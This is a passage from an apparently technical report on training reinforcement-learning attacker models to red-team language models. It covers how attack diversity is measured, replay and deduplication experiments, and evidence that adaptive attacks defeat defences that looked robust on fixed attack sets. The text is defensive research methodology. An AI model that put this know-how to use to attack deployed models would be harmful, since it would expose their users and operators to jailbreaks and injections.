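Some of the measured loss may come from longer attacks, because longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. By the last update, the average attack was 1.89, 1.16 and 2.07 times its original length in the three runs. Tava therefore also compared pairs of attacks within three length bands, which raised the final ADR values to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. All three confidence intervals were below 1 but extended above 0.75, so the attacks had still narrowed, though possibly by less than a quarter.

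This check is imperfect because the longest band had no upper limit, and in runs 1 and 3 that band contained at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs from update 11 onwards. Run 2 is better evidence that length is not the main cause, since its attacks lengthened the least but had the lowest final ADR.

Tava ended the runs partly because of the budget, but decided to do so after seeing that all three intervals were below 0.75 at update 22. Stopping runs when a fluctuating measure is low makes the result look stronger than it is. The final checks used new samples, but 47% to 74% of their texts also appeared in the samples from the last update, so the checks add little independent confirmation. The upper ends of the final intervals were only 0.05 to 0.07 below 0.75, about the size of a typical change between updates. The evidence for some narrowing is much stronger than the evidence for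 a loss of more than a quarter.

How narrow these attackers seem also depends on the measure. At the last update, runs 1 and 3 had nearly the same ADR (0.64 and 0.62). But the published family shares imply that the effective number of families among successful training attacks was about 1.6 in run 1 and 3.9 in run 3. Run 1's attacker used fiction or hypotheticals in 79% of its successes, while run 3's divided most of its successes among four families. The share of near-duplicates, which Tava defined as attacks on the same goal with a similarity above 0.95, rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%. A deduplication filter with that threshold would therefore have left most of the narrowing in place.

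The attacks in Tava's runs narrowed without replay, since every attacker update used only newly written attacks. A developer who sees narrowing in a run with a replay buffer therefore can't assume that the buffer caused it. The buffer may have accelerated the narrowing, slowed it or made no difference.

### A test that isolates the store's effect

To measure the effect of replay, a developer needs to compare runs with and without it that make the same number of calls to the target. Suppose each run can test 320,000 new attacks, with one call per attack and batches of 128. A run that takes half of each batch from replay makes 5,000 updates, while a run without replay makes 2,500. Any difference in the variety of attacks might then come from the extra updates.

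A third version can separate these effects by using each new attack in two successive updates and then discarding it. It makes the same number of calls and updates as the replay version but has no long-term store. Each of the three versions needs to be run with and without deduplication, giving six combinations, because the effects may not be additive. For example, deduplication might help a lot without replay but very little when old attacks already make the batches varied.

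Every version has to deduplicate in the same way, removing near-duplicates from each batch after scoring so that the number of target calls doesn't change. All versions should use trajectory balance, because old attacks would distort the updates of an on-policy algorithm. The target should stay fixed so that outdated rewards don't affect the comparison. The developer should choose the stopping point in advance.

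After training, each attacker writes the same number of new attacks. A judge not used in training scores them, and an embedding model not used for deduplication measures their variety. If the same embedding model did both, the versions with deduplication could score well simply because they trained on the quantity being measured. People also need to label the attack families in a random sample of the new attacks.

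To find out whether more varied attacks lead to better repairs, the developer can retrain copies of the target on equally large attack sets from each version, then test the copies on attack families left out of every set.

Several seeds are essential because runs can differ greatly. In one of Yun and colleagues' tests, a target blocked 33.33% of attacks on average over three runs, with a standard deviation of 47.14 points, which is possible only if it blocked nearly all the attacks in one run and almost none in the other two. Kwon and colleagues' cluster count had a standard deviation of about 13 between runs. If two versions both varied this much, each would need about 14 seeds to reduce twice the standard error of their difference to 10 clusters.

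None of the studies cited so far meets all of these conditions:

| Condition | Studies that meet it, at least in part |
|---|---|
| Replay on and off | *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, with unequal training data and no measure of attack variety |
| Deduplication on and off | None |
| Equal numbers of target calls | Yun and colleagues, who gave the reinforcement-learning methods equal numbers of reward queries |
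| Several seeds | Tava, Yun and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues, with three runs each |
| Held-out attack families | None, though OpenAI withheld whole datasets and a type of task from GPT-5.6's training |
| A judge not used in training | Kwon and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues for DiveR-CT |

Wang and colleagues' *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* comes closest to testing how a store affects variety. It compares ordinary and grid buffers, but both versions used replay.

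Tan and colleagues used the store to penalize attacks that resembled earlier successes. Removing this penalty lowered their variety score from 0.588 to 0.514. Removing the repeated rounds of joint training lowered it to 0.156, so in their system the changing opponents seem to have mattered more than the penalty. Beutel and colleagues tested the parts of their reward separately, but they ran each version only once, so chance could explain small differences.

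### Stored attacks and adaptive attackers

Even a varied store of attacks makes a retrained target look more robust than it is. The developer chose those attacks because they worked on the old target and then trained the new one to resist them, while a real attacker can choose attacks after the retraining.

Suppose ten attack families work against the recipe assistant, but the store contains attacks from only four. After retraining, attacks from those four succeed 2% of the time and attacks from the other six succeed 60% of the time. A test on the stored attacks gives a success rate of 2%, but a new attacker that learns to use the other six families will succeed about 60% of the time on its first attempt and, if attempts are independent, 94% of the time within three.

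In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found gaps of this size in published defences. They tested 12 with *adaptive attacks*, which adjust to the defence they face, using methods that included reinforcement learning and automated search. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

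Three of the 12 defences trained the target on existing or precomputed attacks. One, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, but 96% of the adaptive ones. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning against the other two succeeded in every case tested. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the judge.

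These rates apply to determined attackers with large computing budgets. Nasr and colleagues chose the method most likely to defeat each defence and did not try to measure how much effort each defence adds. A defence that fails their test may still stop casual attackers. But the results show that a low success rate on a fixed set is weak evidence of security.

Later results from Kwon and colleagues show that the measured success rate depends on which attacks are used for testing. They retrained a target on attacks from an attacker trained with ordinary trajectory balance. That attacker then succeeded 4.7% of the time, while their own attacker succeeded 22.5% of the time. Neither attacker had trained against the retrained target, so one that did might succeed even more often.

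The old attacker is a poor substitute for an adaptive one because it has learned to write attacks that the target now resists. If all its attacks fail, GRPO gives it nothing to learn from, and the target can seem secure because the attacker has stopped improving. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that removing a model's safety training does not automatically make it a good attacker either, and that such models need training to exploit a target's weaknesses.

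A new attacker should therefore start from its original weights and train against the retrained target, with at least as many target calls as the first attacker had. If it finds no successes, the developer can train it on an easier target first so that it gains some skill. Using several attackers with different seeds and methods makes the test stronger, and the best attacker's result matters more than the average. Human testers are still useful. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants in a public competition together succeeded in all of them.

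A new attacker's successes can also help to repair the target. Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier work on image classifiers, only training on attacks optimised during the training loop produced meaningful resistance, and only to those kinds of attack. Retraining on each new attacker's successes follows the same principle, but the final version of the target still needs testing against an attacker whose attacks it has not trained on.

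The number of target calls a new attacker needs is a useful result in itself. If the first attacker reached a 50% success rate after 10,000 calls and a new one needs 200,000, the repair has increased the number of calls needed by a factor of 20, even though the target is still vulnerable. A test on stored attacks can't measure this, because those attacks have already been found.
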